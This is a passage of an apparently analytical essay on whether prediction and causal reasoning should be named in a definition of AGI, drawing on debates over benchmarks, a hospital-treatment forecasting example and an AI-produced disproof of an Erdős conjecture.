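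| Bakshi | 23 constraints | Absent | Named | Not AGI |

### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they do and say. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they sort the evidence into three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They conclude that leading language models have reached the first two levels and that few humans reach the third.

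They consider the objection that language models have no world model, and answer that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". So although their definition mentions neither prediction nor causes, their defence of today's models relies on both.

This standard is more demanding than "only" suggests. The network that learned Manhattan taxi routes could continue almost any ordinary journey, but it often failed after a forced detour, so by this standard its model of the streets was poor. A few correct answers about dropped bottles wouldn't be enough either, since the answers could have been in a model's training data. The model would need to handle a wide range of changes, including some that nobody had written about.

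The statistics blog post *To what extent is it true that “All intelligence, human or artificial …”* discusses a stronger claim from the commentary, that all intelligence has to extract structure from correlational data. If "correlational" means passively observed, this is false of a child who presses a switch to see what it does. The claim is much more plausible if the word also covers correlations between the child's actions and their results, but then it does not show that passive data are enough.

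*Nature* published several replies, including one by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. Marcus gives a longer version in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that good benchmark results don't establish the flexibility and reliability that AGI originally meant. In a medical study, models stayed accurate when researchers removed key information from the questions, but became unstable after small changes to the conditions. In another study they cite, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable but used different criteria, and gave confident answers when there was little evidence.

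Marcus and his co-authors conclude that similar behaviour alone is no evidence of whether a system has the processes that general intelligence needs. That goes too far, because their own evidence is behavioural. The researchers in the two studies learned about the models by changing the questions or comparing answers in more detail. Their findings are a good reason to test models under a wider range of conditions, but don't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence.

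Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that we don't fully know how human minds produce behaviour, whereas we know that language models work by predicting tokens. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do, so we needn't credit them with intelligence. To establish that a system is an AGI, we would need evidence of behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

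It is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, since every machine's behaviour has a physical explanation. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, people would presumably still be intelligent. Knowing that a network predicts tokens also doesn't show what it has learned in order to predict them. Researchers knew that Othello-GPT predicted moves, but they had to look inside the network to find that it kept track of the board.

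The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a different objection in the comments at Daily Nous. He argued that intelligence can't be just a matter of producing the right output, because an enormous look-up table could in principle give a sensible reply to anything one typed, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Adding causal reasoning to the definition wouldn't exclude the table if systems were still tested only on their answers, because the table could contain answers to causal questions too. The definition would have to specify something about how the system works, which Burnell and colleagues deliberately avoid.

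### Should a definition name them?

The argument against including prediction and causal reasoning in a definition of AGI is that the requirement would be either redundant or arbitrary. If a system needs these abilities to perform generally, then every system that performs generally already has them, and a separate requirement excludes no additional systems. If a system can perform generally without them, the requirement would exclude it for no good reason.

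The first half of this argument assumes we can tell when a system performs generally. But testers can try only a limited number of tasks, and most of these resemble tasks in the training data. A system may pass them all and still fail when conditions change.

The two hospitals with opposite treatment policies, the first treating mostly severe cases and the second mostly mild ones, show how this could happen. Suppose we train two predictors on the first hospital's records. One knows only whether each patient had the treatment, and the other also knows how severe the case was. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, would be:

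| Predictor | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Treatment and severity | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The simpler predictor looks only a little worse at the first hospital. At the second, it is barely better than always answering 50%, because it predicts more deaths among treated patients when there are actually fewer. A tester whose checklist included causal reasoning would be more likely to test the predictor at the second hospital.

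Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument for testing abilities separately. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of its work each time, but this becomes impractical when a job takes weeks. A model can also work around weak forecasting by copying a betting market's price, unless the question has no market. It can work around weak causal reasoning by repeating a textbook's account of a drug, but this won't help with a new drug. Testers who know which ability they want to measure also know which source of help to remove.

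Burnell and colleagues note that if a model can search the internet during a test of its memory for history, the test measures how well it searches. They still favour testing complete systems, including built-in tools, and say that the people in the comparison should have the same tools. So if a model can see market prices when it forecasts, the people it is compared with should see them too.

But the second hospital exposed the weak predictor, and testers can include a second hospital without using the word "causal". A test with "causal" in its name may also leave the conditions unchanged. A program that used only superficial features of the questions scored 87% on CLadder. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend rephrasing questions to catch memorised answers, but rephrasing a question about the first hospital wouldn't reveal the predictor's mistake.

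The objection that the requirement is arbitrary is weaker when the requirement is for causal knowledge in general. It is hard to see how a system could run a hospital well for ten years, develop drugs that work and cope with two epidemics without any information about what its actions would change. Theorems about agents that succeed at many goals support this view. If such a system scored no better than chance on a set of causal puzzles, we should suspect that the puzzles were a poor test before deciding that the system wasn't intelligent.

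The requirement is more likely to be arbitrary if it sets a standard that most adults would fail, such as the accuracy of superforecasters. Comparing systems with a representative sample of adults avoids this by using a standard that ordinary people meet.

Simplicity and fruitfulness are two of Carnap's criteria for a good definition. Naming prediction and causal reasoning in the definition of AGI makes it less simple but possibly more fruitful, because it directs testers to things they might otherwise miss. A list of tests can provide the same benefit without changing what "AGI" means, and is easier to revise if a test turns out to be bad. There is therefore a good case for testing prediction and causal reasoning under changed conditions, but a much weaker one for including them in the definition.

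### Mathematics as a test case

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a square give four such pairs, but the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that for a large number of points, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

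The proof didn't require forecasting any event or inferring what causes what. Mathematicians ask "what if" questions, such as what would follow if there were a largest prime number, but these are about what one statement implies, not what would happen if somebody changed something in the world. Advanced reasoning therefore doesn't always involve causal inference.

Prediction in a broader sense is harder to rule out. Developers train language models to predict text, and anyone looking for a proof has to judge which approach is likely to work. Trying a construction and seeing where it fails is also a bit like doing an experiment. But these activities are very different from predicting elections or working out whether a drug saves lives.

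Marcus and his co-authors don't think AI proofs of Erdős problems are evidence of general intelligence. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that such results mostly reflect an ability to search and recombine known techniques quickly. But human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, often with great originality. Marcus and his co-authors add that some of the problems stayed open because few people had worked on them, though this doesn't apply to the unit distance conjecture, which was well known for 80 years.

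But they are right that mathematics alone isn't enough. Imagine a machine that can prove any provable theorem but can't suggest why a kettle has stopped heating. Under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, it would get 10% for mathematics and perhaps a few points for reasoning. It would also fail the definitions that require doing most valuable work or almost all human cognitive tasks. All of these definitions exclude the machine without a separate line about causes, which supports the view that naming causal reasoning would be redundant.

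The proof shows only that the OpenAI model didn't need causal inference for this problem. It doesn't show that the model had no causal knowledge, or that a system could do everything people do without any. Causal reasoning could still be necessary for AGI even though some impressive achievements don't depend on it.

### What a requirement would change

Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". If prediction and causal reasoning were added to the definition of AGI, the effect on Huang's claim would depend on the exact requirement.

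If AGI had to apply causal information about as well as a typical adult, GPT-6 Astra would probably pass. It solved 96% of the *CausalDS* tasks, although nobody has reported how well people do on them. GPT-4 would have struggled to meet the same requirement in 2023, when it answered 62% of CLadder's yes-or-no questions correctly. All the leading models would meet a requirement to forecast as well as the general public. It is less clear whether any would meet a requirement to match the best human forecasters, since the best bots have tied with a team of professionals but some individual professionals still beat every bot.

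Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks could therefore accept a modest requirement for both abilities and still conclude that AGI is here. Bakshi would disagree, because his list has 22 other entries, including embodiment and taking part in institutions. Under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5's most serious failure was that it couldn't form long-term memories, and a perfect score on causal reasoning wouldn't have changed that. Much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is about abilities other than prediction and causal reasoning.

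A requirement to discover causes would be harder to meet, or at least harder to check. It would be unfair to require a human-level system to discover causes new to science, since most adults have never done so. But nearly all can find out why a lamp won't turn on by changing the bulb, trying another socket and checking whether the neighbours have power. Coding agents already do something similar when they change one line of a program at a time to find a bug. There is much less evidence that AI systems can do this outside software, where nobody has listed the possible causes and each test takes time or might break something.
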